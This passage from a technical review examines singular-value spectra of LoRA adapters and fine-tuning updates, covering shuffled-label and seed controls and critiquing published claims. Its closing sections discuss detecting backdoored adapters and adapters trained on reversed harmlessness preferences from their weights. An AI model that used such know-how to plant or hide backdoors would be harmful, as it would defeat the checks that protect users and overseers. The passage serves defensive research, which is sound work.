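Loftus and Altaf also measured different things. Loftus examined whole weight matrices, which contain both the random starting weights and what the network learned, whereas Altaf subtracted the starting weights first. Scrambling text also changes the model's inputs, which randomizing labels does not, so the concentrated spectrum could come from the unusual inputs rather than from the lack of anything to learn.

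It is therefore hard to predict whether shuffling the labels will flatten or steepen an adapter's spectrum. A shuffled-label adapter that has memorized its data might have a flatter spectrum than one trained on the real labels, while a shuffled-label adapter whose training stopped early might have a steeper one.

### What LoRA experiments add

There appears to be no published spectrum of a LoRA adapter trained on fully shuffled labels, so the direct evidence comes from whole networks and full-size updates. However, several studies have trained adapters on data with some wrong labels, and these show how the rank limit affects memorization.

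Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that a rank-r update to a d × k matrix can't reproduce every possible set of labels once the number of examples exceeds the update's r(d + k − r) free parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this limit is about 8,200 examples at nominal rank 1 and 131,000 at nominal rank 16. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an adapter below the limit can memorize its labels, and Steele describes it as a qualitative guide for classification.

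Steele also predicts when memorization begins. In a simplified model of training, the adapter first learns the patterns that correct labels share, and later adds new singular directions to fit individual wrong labels. The time before this change is proportional to ln(1/η), where η is the fraction of wrong labels. Other things equal, it is about a third as long with 60% wrong labels as with 20%. If the prediction holds for real adapters, spectra saved during training with some wrong labels should gain directions late in the run. A detection method based on the related idea that high-rank adapters memorize more wrong labels reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.1% on news articles. This result supports the link between rank and memorization but doesn't test the predicted change in the spectrum.

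The most useful measurements come from Ma (2026), *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*. Ma trained adapters on Qwen2.5-7B to sort 5,000 news articles into categories, after giving 20% of them a wrong label. The stable rank here is not divided by the maximum.

| Trained weights | Accuracy on training labels | Stable rank of update |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, nominal rank 1 | 80.7% | 1.0 |
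| LoRA, nominal rank 8 | 89.8% | 1.3 |
| LoRA, nominal rank 64 | 100% | 1.5 |
| LoRA, nominal rank 448 | 100% | 1.9 |
| LoRA, nominal rank 3,584 | 100% | 3.1 |
| All weights of the same matrices | 100% | 15.0 |

At nominal rank 1, the model reproduced about as many labels as were correct. At nominal rank 64, it reproduced all of them, including 1,000 wrong ones, but the stable rank rose only from 1.0 to 1.5. On average, roughly two thirds of the energy was in the top direction. A low stable rank is therefore no evidence that an adapter learned a simple rule rather than memorizing. The information about individual articles may be in the weaker directions, which contribute little to stable rank.

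In the last row, training the same matrices without the LoRA factors, on the same noisy labels, gave a stable rank ten times that of the rank-64 adapter. The form of the update affected stable rank more than the difference between fitting 80% of the labels and fitting all of them. In a related experiment on an image model, Ma froze A and changed only how uneven its singular values were. The stable rank of the update was 26.3 when the singular values were equal and 19.9 when the largest was five times the smallest. These runs all had noisy labels, so they can't show how much the noise itself altered the spectrum.

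Ma's results also qualify Steele's counting argument. The image model's final classification layer had 19,300 trainable parameters, almost four times the number of training images, but training that layer alone reproduced only 66.5% of the noisy labels. Analysts therefore have to measure a control's training accuracy to know whether it has memorized its labels.

Some evidence suggests that memorization depends on weak directions. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of BERT on text with noisy labels. They added a penalty that shrinks every singular value of the update by about the same amount at each step, so weak directions lose proportionally more than strong ones. With 60% of the labels replaced at random, this penalty improved accuracy on clean test data by up to 4.6 percentage points over a standard penalty on the update's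 size. Removing weak directions seems to have reduced memorization more than useful learning, which agrees with the idea that fitting random labels requires many directions.

### Building a matched control

A control for an adapter should keep the settings listed earlier and permute only the labels. Two comparisons show that training length is the hardest setting to match.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used LoRA to adapt a model of brain recordings, with either correct or scrambled labels. On a two-way diagnosis task, the average score was 0.8397 with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones. This near tie is weak evidence that the labels made no difference, because the correct-label runs could last up to 20 epochs (passes through the data) and the scrambled-label runs only 10. The runs also had different stopping rules and unpaired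 seeds. The paper therefore treats the comparison as descriptive, not as a test of the labels. The same mismatches would make a comparison of the adapters' spectra equally uncertain.

Altaf's runs show how large the effect of a mismatch can be. The Python files were long, so training on the same number of tokens (words or word fragments) took only about 680 steps for code, compared with 1,840 for instructions. With tokens matched, Qwen's stable ranks were 0.094 for code and 0.097 for instructions. When Altaf matched steps instead, which took about 2.5 times as many code tokens, the stable rank for code rose to 0.114. That increase of 0.020 was several times the difference between code and instructions with tokens matched.

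Permuting labels on the same inputs avoids this problem, since each step processes the same examples. Permuting answers can reintroduce it, because a long answer may follow a long prompt and exceed the length limit. Padding or cutting answers to similar lengths would help. The control should also compute the loss on the same parts of the text as the run it is compared with. Altaf's instruction runs computed the loss only on the answers, while the Wikipedia and code runs computed it on every token, so the runs processed matching amounts of text but were trained to predict different amounts.

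With equal steps and tokens, the two updates are often close in size too, because Adam's step size depends only weakly on gradient size. In Altaf's data, the DPO update and its control were equally large, and scrambling the text changed the size of Qwen's update by only 2%, but SmolLM2's scrambled update was 20% larger. Rescaling the finished update can't correct for this, since stable rank and the other measures of shape ignore overall size. The analyst would have to compare saved checkpoints where the two updates are the same size, and those would come from different steps.

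An adapter trained on shuffled labels often can't reach the same training loss as one trained on the real labels. In Ma's image experiment, a rank-1 adapter reproduced 94.8% of clean labels after 40 epochs but only 74.6% when a fifth of the labels were wrong. It would probably do much worse with every label shuffled, and extra training might never close the gap. A higher nominal rank could close it, but would also raise the maximum number of nonzero singular values. At ranks where the shuffled-label adapter can catch up, the extra steps let A move further, as noted earlier, and usually make the update larger.

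No single control run can match the real run's steps, tokens, update size and loss at once. The best default is to match steps and tokens, which requires no decisions after seeing the results, and to report the loss and update size of both runs. If the control can reach the real adapter's loss, a second comparison at equal loss shows whether the spectra differ only because one adapter fits its labels better.

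### How many control runs

One control run shows what is possible without informative labels, but it can't give a small p-value. With the add-one formula, p is 1/2 if the real adapter beats a single control and 1/6 if it beats five. Reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 controls, and with 19 the real adapter has to beat all of them. Ahnouch and Elaachak list repeated training among the possible nulls for adapters, but each draw then requires a training run, which the factor shuffles in their audit do not. Altaf's DPO experiment took between 3.6 and 8.6 hours per run on a small GPU, so 19 controls would take roughly three to seven days.

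Nineteen controls are enough to reach p = 0.05 only if the analyst decides in advance whether a steeper or a flatter spectrum counts as extreme. Shuffled labels can produce either, and a two-sided test needs 39 controls to reach the same level. Each control should have its own permutation of the labels. The controls must otherwise be treated the same way as the real adapter. If the real adapter is the best of five attempts, for example, each control should be too.

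Testing every weight matrix separately requires many more controls. With 19 controls, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a level of 10% would find nothing among the 168 matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B unless at least 84 of them had the smallest possible p-value. Detecting an effect in just one matrix would require 1,679 controls. It is more practical to test a single number for the whole adapter, such as the average stable rank. To look for an effect in any matrix, the analyst can take each run's largest deviation, across its matrices, from the average of all the runs, and compare the real adapter's value with those of the controls.

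Repeating the real training as well reduces the total number of runs needed. With three real and three shuffled runs, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are the real ones. If the labels make no difference to the spectrum, the probability that all three real adapters have a higher stable rank than all three controls is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. This design tests a training recipe rather than one particular adapter, so testing a single file from a public repository still requires the 19 controls.

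## Repeating training with different seeds

Besides providing a comparison for shuffled-label training, repeating the real training with different seeds shows how much an adapter's singular values vary from run to run, and so how large a difference between two adapters has to be to exceed that variation. It also shows whether independent runs produce the same singular directions.

In LoRA, the seed usually sets the initial values of A, the order of the training examples and any dropout. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so its seed affects only the order and the dropout. Repeating full fine-tuning with different seeds therefore doesn't capture the variation caused by LoRA's random initialization of A.

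### How much the singular values vary

Altaf repeated seven of the full fine-tuning runs once each, with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. The table gives the stable rank of both updates as a share of the maximum.

| Training data | Qwen, first and second run | SmolLM2, first and second run |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097, 0.096 | 0.025, 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093, 0.092 | 0.020, 0.020 |
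| Code | 0.094, 0.094 | 0.034, 0.034 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 0.053, 0.054 | – |

On SmolLM2, the second run never differed from the first by more than 0.0003, while the kinds of data differ by about 0.005 or more, so the data clearly affects the spectrum there. On Qwen, the confidence intervals include zero, so Altaf found no reliable difference between instructions, Wikipedia and code. Yet both instruction runs are above both code runs, which are above both Wikipedia runs. If the data made no difference, the three pairs would separate this cleanly, in some order, one time in 15.

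That is only a hint, but it doesn't contradict the intervals. They come from resampling the network's layers, so they show whether a difference is consistent from layer to layer, not whether it would recur if training were repeated. A difference confined to a few layers could recur in repeated runs without being consistent across layers.

Two runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate from two runs, compared with 0.6 to 2.9 times for five runs. The close agreement of all seven pairs makes a large spread unlikely, but only for averages over the whole network. Each Qwen figure averages 168 matrices. If these varied independently, single matrices would typically change by about √168, or 13, times as much as the average. A change of 0.001 in the average would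 then mean changes of about 0.013 in single matrices, which is large compared with the query matrices' average stable rank of 0.032.

Adapters probably vary more across seeds than full-size updates do, because each seed draws a new A₀. In the earlier calculation with uninformative labels and half of the input energy in one direction, the top singular value depends mainly on how much of that direction A₀ keeps. This amount is the sum of the squares of r random numbers, so its standard deviation is √(2/r) times its mean, or 35% at r = 16. For the same layer and inputs, about two thirds of seeds would give a stable rank between 1.7 and 2.3. At r = 64, the range narrows to between 1.8 and 2.2. An analyst who compared one matrix in two adapters, with one seed each, could mistake a difference caused by the seeds for a difference between tasks.

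### The overlap expected by chance

Testing whether directions recur requires the overlap that two unrelated subspaces would have. Let u₁, …, uₖ be perpendicular unit vectors that span one k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and let v₁, …, vₖ span another. Their subspace overlap is

(1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

If the second subspace is random, each vⱼ is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each (uᵢ · vⱼ)² averages 1/d. The sum has k² such terms, so the expected overlap is (1/k) × k² × (1/d) = k/d.

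For k = 16 and d = 896, the width of Qwen2.5-0.5B, chance overlap is 16/896, or about 0.018. The standard deviation across random pairs is about √2/d, or 0.0016, so an overlap of 0.03 in a single matrix would be far above chance.

The chance level differs between matrices in the same network. Qwen's key and value matrices have only 128 outputs, so two random 16-dimensional subspaces of their output space overlap by 0.125. For the two feed-forward matrices with 4,864 outputs, the overlap is 0.003, and the average over all seven types of matrix is 0.04. An overlap of 0.125 would therefore be well above chance for a query matrix, even though it is the chance level for a value matrix.

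Subspace overlap also depends on the choice of k. It counts all k directions equally, so a few strong recurring directions can be masked by many weak ones. For example, two adapters of nominal rank 16 might share their strongest output direction exactly, while their other 15 directions are random in a 4,096-dimensional space. Their overlap is then 1 at k = 1 but only 0.066 at k = 16, even if the shared direction holds 90% of each adapter's energy. Reporting the overlap at several values of k avoids this problem.

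### A shared seed makes unrelated adapters look alike

Two adapters trained with the same seed often start from the same A₀. Since A may stay close to its starting value, the trained A matrices can look alike even if the adapters learned nothing in common.

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for RoBERTa-large on one task, MRPC, with five random seeds, and on four language tasks with either the same initialization or different ones. The similarity of the A matrices depended on their initialization, while the B matrices were similar across seeds on the same task and dissimilar across tasks.

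A newer study, *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, repeated the comparison on LLaMA2-7B with rank-8 adapters for classification and summarization. It confirmed the result for A but only part of the result for B, whose similarity stayed roughly the same whether the task, the seed or both differed. The choice of tasks may explain this, since both came from the same instruction-and-answer dataset and shared a format, whereas the RoBERTa tasks were separate benchmarks with different kinds of labels. The two studies also used different similarity measures.

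The artifact has already misled people. According to *Rethinking Parameter Sharing*, HydraLoRA and FedSA-LoRA share A and keep B separate because their designers saw that A matrices from different tasks or users were alike and attributed this to shared knowledge. In a test with eight participants, each training on a different language task, sharing B instead raised the average score across all tasks from 44.3 to 66.3 out of 100. This supports the claim that the similar A matrices held little common knowledge, but only indirectly, because the test measures how useful each matrix is to share.

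Adapters that start alike stay closer together when the learning rate is low. Zhuang and colleagues trained image-classification adapters from almost identical starting points, 0.02 apart on average, and from independent ones, 1.155 apart. At a learning rate of 0.00005, adapters with nearly the same start ended 0.05 apart, compared with 1.70 for independent starts. At 0.001, the distances were 1.71 and 3.12. A high learning rate can therefore make it hard to recognize a shared start that would be obvious after training at a low one.

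Comparing the stored factors can also make identical adapters look unrelated. For example, suppose an adapter with r = 2 has columns b₁ and b₂ in B and rows a₁ and a₂ in A. Replacing these with b₂, −b₁ and a₂, −a₁ leaves BA, the span of B's columns and the span of A's rows unchanged. But the cosine between the old and new A, flattened into vectors, is zero because a₁ · a₂ − a₂ · a₁ = 0. Comparisons should therefore use the spans or the product BA.

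The same problem affects averaging. Zhuang and colleagues averaged the factors of two adapters trained from different seeds on the same commonsense tasks, and accuracy dropped to 39%, on tasks where ordinary LoRA adapters score about 80%. The product of the averaged factors is

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Each adapter's own update has only a quarter of its original weight, and the last two terms combine factors that never trained together. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the two seeds learned different updates. If both adapters had the same A, averaging the factors would give exactly the average of the two updates.

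A shared seed still affects comparisons that use BA, however. If two adapters keep nearly the same A, the input directions of both updates lie in nearly the same r-dimensional subspace whatever the data, so their input-side overlap will be close to 1. The output directions come from B, which starts at zero, so a shared A₀ does not force them to agree in this way. An analyst who doesn't know the seeds can first compare the spans of the A matrices. Independent starts give an initial overlap of about r/n, or 0.004 for r = 16 and n = 4,096. A much larger overlap between adapters trained on unrelated data suggests a common start.

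### Directions that recur from independent starts

When they introduced LoRA in 2021, Hu and colleagues trained two adapters of nominal rank 64 on GPT-3 from different seeds and compared the leading singular vectors of A, varying how many they included. In a layer halfway through the network, the two runs shared several directions, more for the query matrix than for the value matrix. Two random Gaussian matrices shared none. Hu and colleagues concluded that the query update had the higher intrinsic rank. From a similar comparison between adapters of ranks 8 and 64, they suggested that the remaining directions might be mostly noise.

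Hu and colleagues' result appears to conflict with the later finding that A matrices from different seeds are dissimilar. Both can hold because they differ in k, the number of directions compared. The comparison on LLaMA2-7B averages over all r directions of A, most of which may still be close to their random start, while Hu and colleagues also looked at the top few separately. Their result is weakened by the fact that the ranking of directions within A depends on how the adapter happens to split its update between A and B.

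Altaf's newer comparison avoids the problem by using the update itself. The table gives the overlap between the top 16 output directions of pairs of full-size updates, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Updates compared | Qwen | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
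| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The training data affects the directions far more than it affects the stable rank. On SmolLM2, the directions from two instruction runs overlap four times as much as those from an instruction run and a Wikipedia run, although the stable ranks of the instruction and Wikipedia runs differ by only 0.005.

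But much of the recurrence does not depend on the particular data. On Qwen, about two thirds of the overlap above chance between repeated runs also appears between runs on different kinds of data. On SmolLM2, the share is about a quarter. Even runs on instructions and runs on scrambled Wikipedia text, which share neither task nor word order, overlap four to five times as much as random subspaces.

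The pretrained model is a likely reason for the overlap between runs. A layer's gradient combines its inputs with the errors passed back from later layers. Every run starts with the same pretrained layers, so the earlier layers produce inputs with similar strong directions for almost any text, and the later layers amplify errors in similar directions. Independent runs can therefore find the same directions even if they learn different things. Vocabulary may also contribute. On SmolLM2, adapters trained on Wikipedia overlap more with those trained on scrambled Wikipedia than with those trained on code, as one would expect if vocabulary affected the directions.

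Recurrence across seeds is good evidence that a direction is reproducible, but it reveals little about what the direction represents. A direction can be linked to a task only if repeated runs overlap more with each other than with runs that lack the task's information but share everything else. Altaf's preference-trained model fails this test, since it overlapped with the half-swapped control about as much as with its own repeat.

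The repeats changed both the seed and the data sample, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. Runs on identical examples might overlap more. The new samples do strengthen the case that the directions belong to a kind of data instead of particular examples. A longer code run, with about 2.5 times as many tokens, overlapped with the first code run by 0.37 on Qwen and 0.54 on SmolLM2, well above the figures for the second seed. Shared files could explain the difference if the long run included many of them, but longer training might also make the leading directions more distinct.

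### Adapters that are nearly perpendicular

For adapters, a random A₀ makes whole updates hard to compare across seeds. Suppose two adapters receive exactly the same gradient G but start from independent A₀ matrices that hardly move. As derived earlier, each update is then roughly proportional to GP, where P projects each row onto a random r-dimensional subspace and keeps about r/n of G's energy. The inner product of the two updates involves both projections and averages (r/n)² times G's energy. The cosine between the updates is therefore about

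(r/n)² / (r/n) = r/n,

or 0.002 for r = 8 and n = 4,096. These adapters learned from identical gradients, yet their updates are almost perpendicular.

The output directions of the two updates can still agree completely. If G has rank one, with output direction u and input direction v, both updates have output direction u. Their input directions are the projections of v onto two unrelated subspaces, which are nearly orthogonal to each other. A tiny cosine between independently initialized adapters is therefore no evidence that they learned different things.

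Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, derived this reference for a large comparison of real adapters. They trained 150 rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different Wikipedia article and questions about it. Across all 11,175 pairs, the cosine between updates averaged 0.0066 and was always between 0.004 and 0.013.

| Pairs of adapters | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Independent random rank-8 updates | 0 (standard deviation 0.00002) |
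| Same gradient, independent and frozen A₀ | 0.0018 |
| Trained on different articles | 0.0066 |

Compared with random updates, even the least similar pair has a similarity 192 standard deviations above zero. That similarity is still tiny in absolute terms, so an analyst could argue either that the adapters share a real structure or that they are practically unrelated. The middle row is a more useful reference because it shows the similarity that identical gradients would give with frozen A matrices. The observed mean is nearly four times that value, so Pulici and colleagues conclude that the A matrices moved toward input directions that the adapters share.

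The output directions also overlapped more than expected by chance. Pulici and colleagues report 0.155, compared with 0.051 for random subspaces, but their measure is the square root of the overlap used here. In average squared cosines, the overlap is at least 0.024, compared with about 0.003 by chance, so the ratio is larger than the threefold one they published.

The adapters' behavior confirms that nearly perpendicular updates can have similar effects. When the prompt included the article, an adapter trained on a different, randomly chosen article gave 82% of the improvement over the base model that the article's own adapter gave. When the model had to recall facts without the article, the other article's adapter gave only 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the adapters had learned to extract answers from a supplied text, a shared skill that is hard to detect from the small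 cosines between their updates.

The similarities were also more closely related to the text than to the questions. Pulici and colleagues trained some adapters on one article's text with another article's questions. Distances between these adapters had a rank correlation of 0.22 with differences in meaning between the texts, but only 0.03 with differences in meaning between the articles the questions came from. This fits the view that inputs shape the directions. However, the training loss covered the article as well as the answers, so the text was also most of what the adapters learned to predict.

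How to interpret the 0.0066 cosine depends on the seeds, which Pulici and colleagues do not report. Their reference value of 0.0018 applies only if each adapter started from its own A₀. A script that sets the same seed before every run could give all 150 adapters the same A₀. Identical gradients would then produce a cosine near 1, and 0.0066 would mean that the adapters had almost nothing in common. A shared A₀ seems unlikely, because every adapter trained on the same instruction template and acquired the same reading skill, which should then have produced much larger cosines. Comparing the spans of the A matrices would show whether the adapters shared A₀.

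The study also trained only one adapter per article in each training condition. Two adapters trained on the same article from different seeds would show how large the cosine gets when the content is identical. If their cosine were also about 0.007, the similarity between adapters for different articles would come entirely from what all the runs share. If it were several times higher, the difference would measure how much of an adapter's update depends on its article.

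## What the baselines do to published claims

Researchers have used singular spectra to argue that post-training is shallow, that an adapter's weights reveal its training objective, that backdoors leave a spectral signature, and that some singular directions are useful while others are harmful. Most of the measurements are sound, but comparing them with the right baseline changes which conclusions they support.

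### Is post-training superficial?

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it a style of answering. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in the weights by comparing seven Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions. The effective rank of the full weight matrix W was almost the same in each pair. One key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. The paper inferred that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of W, and with them the knowledge from pretraining.

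Effective rank can't support that inference because it doesn't depend on the singular vectors. Multiplying W by a random rotation would leave every singular value unchanged but scramble the layer's output.

The study also had no baseline for how much another change of the same size would alter the effective rank. Altaf supplied one by adding random updates to the matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, each with the same energy as the real update to that matrix. The table shows the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

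| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus Gaussian update | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base plus update with the real singular values but random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Post-trained model | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The random updates barely changed the effective rank but almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. Both effects follow from the size of the update, which is 12.7% of the size of the weights. A random update is nearly perpendicular to W, so it increases the sum of the squared singular values by only 0.127², or 1.6%. But it shifts each matrix's output by about 13% for an input in a random direction, and these shifts build up from layer to layer.

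The update that kept the real singular values but not their directions lowered accuracy about as much as Gaussian noise did. For this model, the singular values of ΔW alone therefore contain almost none of what the model learned in post-training. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that hit the length limit, but the finished answers were right only 7–8% of the time, compared with 63% for the base model. Altaf ran this test on one model and one task.

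Across the seven pairs Altaf measured, the real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random updates of the same size, which gives Wu and colleagues some support. This is evidence of structure, but it doesn't show whether the structure is shallow.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, offer further evidence that singular values change little in post-training. They studied 12 series of post-trained models, and the singular values before and after post-training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 in every case. They also wrote each update in the coordinates of W's singular vectors. Diagonal entries change the strength of existing directions, while off-diagonal entries connect existing input directions to different output directions. For rectangular matrices, part of the update can also lie outside these coordinates. With the diagonal part removed, the model stayed within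 4.3 points of its full score on math benchmarks in 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had helped.

Both results need a baseline. Any update smaller than about 1.4% of the weights leaves that cosine above 0.9999, whatever its directions. The diagonal part held at most 1.1% of the update's energy in all but two series, so removing it might do little whatever it contained. Qi and colleagues therefore tried removing a random part of the same size. In most series, neither removal had an effect beyond noise. In one of the two exceptions, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points and the random removal lowered it by 15.2, which supports their view that the diagonal matters less. In the other, where a small model had learned to imitate a much larger reasoning model, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 20.3 points, so changes to singular values can matter even if they usually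 don't.

The superficial alignment hypothesis may still be right. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tests it by measuring how many bits of additional program a model needs to reach a given score. Post-training raised SmolLM3's math accuracy from 58.4% to 82.8%, and afterward programs larger than about 10,000 bits added little. The post-training data included the benchmark's training set, which could explain part of the effect. But this test does measure how accessible an ability is, whereas the effective rank of W stays nearly constant even when an update ruins the model.

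### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit post-trained models. Their method computes the effective rank of the update ΔW, rounds it up to K, and keeps the K largest singular values unchanged. It multiplies the rest by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, whichever works best on a separate math test. The average score on five benchmarks rose for all seven models, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

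The two largest gains each came mostly from one benchmark. About 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's average gain came from HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and about 80% of Qwen3-0.6B's came from GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so this rise amounts to about ten more correct answers.

The effective rank of a full-size update is close to that of noise, so the cutoff is very high. In Qwen3-0.6B, the edit leaves 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy unchanged. Altaf tested whether such a small edit has any effect, and whether a spectral cutoff works better than shrinking every direction equally.

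| Edit to Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, at least one of eight attempts | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% | 25.9% |
| Weak directions × 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% | 26.9% |
| Weak directions × 0.5 | 63.1% | 85.9% | 26.4% |
| Whole update shrunk evenly (more strongly for GPQA) | 65.8% | 87.8% | 22.9% |

The spectral edit had no detectable effect on either benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the confidence intervals rule out a five-point gain under Altaf's settings, but not a gain of one to three points. Altaf used shorter answers than Wu and colleagues, who also report gains in the model's "thinking" mode, which Altaf didn't test.

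Shrinking all directions equally helped on GSM8K but probably lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that simple scaling often fails. The size of an update clearly matters, but there is no good evidence that effective rank identifies which directions to shrink.

### Can a spectrum reveal the training objective?

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, a study by Roi Paul, claims that an adapter's weights reveal what its training aimed at. Paul made 38 adapters of nominal rank 8 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

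- ten "healthy" adapters, from supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses
- eight from DPO with reversed harmlessness preferences
- six from DPO with reversed helpfulness preferences
- ten made without gradient training, by writing directions from the model's activations into the adapter (a form of activation steering)
- four from an earlier experiment

A logistic regression on features of each adapter's 56 updates separated the main categories perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 for every pair.

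The comparison of healthy and DPO adapters is confounded by seed. The healthy adapters used varied seeds, while all the DPO adapters from the main experiment used seed 42, and a shared seed can by itself make adapters look alike. It can affect the singular values because the energy that A₀ keeps from a strong input direction varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of 50% of the mean at nominal rank 8, by the earlier formula. Adapters with the same A₀ share these variations in all 56 matrices, so a classifier could partly be separating the adapters by seed. The two groups also differ in training method, so the result can't show that the classifier detects harmful training in particular.

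Paul's comparison between the two DPO groups is much better because the adapters share the seed, optimizer and other settings, and differ only in which part of the preference dataset was reversed. A separate analysis that ignored the group labels gave the same answer. The main axis of variation among the DPO updates separated the two objectives completely and had no correlation with the number of training steps.

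The test set for this comparison had only five adapters, three from one group and two from the other, which makes six pairs to rank. A random ranking would get all six right one time in ten. Paul reports an AUC of 0.50 using only the query matrices, 0.83 using only the value matrices and 1.00 using both, which correspond to three, five and six correct pairs. This is too little evidence to conclude that query matrices show that an adapter has changed and value matrices show how.

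The adapters within each DPO group are also not independent. They were trained on 200 examples for 50 to 2,000 steps, and the longest runs went through the data 80 times. With the same seed and examples, a longer run probably repeats much of a shorter one, apart from differences in the learning-rate schedule. The training and test sets may therefore contain near-copies of the same adapter.

Even perfect classification of many independent adapters would not show whether the classifier had detected the training objective or the training text. The harmlessness and helpfulness data contain different prompts and responses, and inputs alone can shape an update. A swapped-preference control would separate the two effects by training three groups of adapters on the same harmlessness pairs, with the preferences original, fully reversed, or reversed in a random half. Each group would use the same set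 of several seeds. If a classifier could distinguish the fully reversed adapters from the half-swapped ones on new seeds, the preferences themselves would have had a detectable effect. Altaf's real and half-swapped preferences produced nearly identical updates, which suggests that detecting such an effect could be difficult.

Distinguishing original from fully reversed preferences could be even harder. Swapping a pair initially reverses its gradient, so reversing every pair makes B move in the opposite direction while A moves in the same one. This changes the update from ΔW to −ΔW, which has the same singular values. The singular vectors also match except for their signs, and a singular value decomposition leaves the signs of the output vectors arbitrary. Early in training, an adapter that favors harmful responses can therefore have the same spectrum as one that favors harmless responses.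 The symmetry weakens as the model moves away from its starting point.

Paul's classifier also relied mostly on singular vectors. The coefficients for features that compared an adapter's output directions with those of healthy adapters were about ten times as large as the coefficients for spectral shape, and about thirty times as large as those for size. The paper is inconsistent about whether shape alone is enough. It states in one passage that a pilot study showed shape was not enough, but in another it reports an AUC of 1.00 from shape features in a pilot with six adapters.

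The classifier failed on adapters made by a different method. After training on healthy and DPO adapters, it gave every steering adapter a lower risk score than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul takes this to mean that steering and DPO move the weights in opposite directions from the healthy average. The AUC alone doesn't show this, because a steering adapter could score below all the DPO adapters and still above all the healthy ones. The steering adapters also failed to produce coherent text, as Paul acknowledges, so they are a poor test of whether the classifier would work on functioning adapters made by another method.

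The link to behavior has a similar problem. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and compliance with harmful requests was 0.72, but this mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. Within the harmlessness group, the size of the update had a correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. The number of training steps had nearly the same correlation, 0.986, so size may only reflect how long the adapter trained.

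Paul limits the main conclusion to a "controlled manufacturing regime", and the results support a narrower version of it. With one seed and one recipe, training on two different sets of reversed preferences produced recognizably different updates. The study doesn't show that the objective caused the difference, or that singular values alone would be enough to detect it.

### Do backdoors leave a spectral signature?

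Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report perfect detection of backdoored adapters for three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained a separate detector for each model on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The detectors used five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the size of the update, the top singular value, its share of the sum of the singular values, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the entries, which measures how heavy-tailed they are.

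With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. In a repository of 10,000 clean adapters, that would mean 580 false alarms. A more serious problem is that the clean and backdoored adapters may have differed in more than the backdoor. The clean ones came from eight datasets, including general instructions, math, code and sentiment classification. The paper does not state the base data or the number of training steps for the backdoored ones. If they were trained on a different mix of data or for longer, the detector could be detecting that difference. The clean test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used to build the detector, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would flag a clean adapter trained on a new dataset.

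Two findings support Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The two measures of size were the weakest individual features, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65, so a simple difference in update size doesn't explain the result. They also examined the words that the top singular direction promotes in Llama. The attacker's target word was almost never among the top 20 for clean adapters, but its average rank was about 5 for the most heavily poisoned ones. This is fairly direct evidence that a strong backdoor can dominate an update's top direction, but it required examining the direction itself and already knowing the target word, which a person screening unknown adapters wouldn't know.

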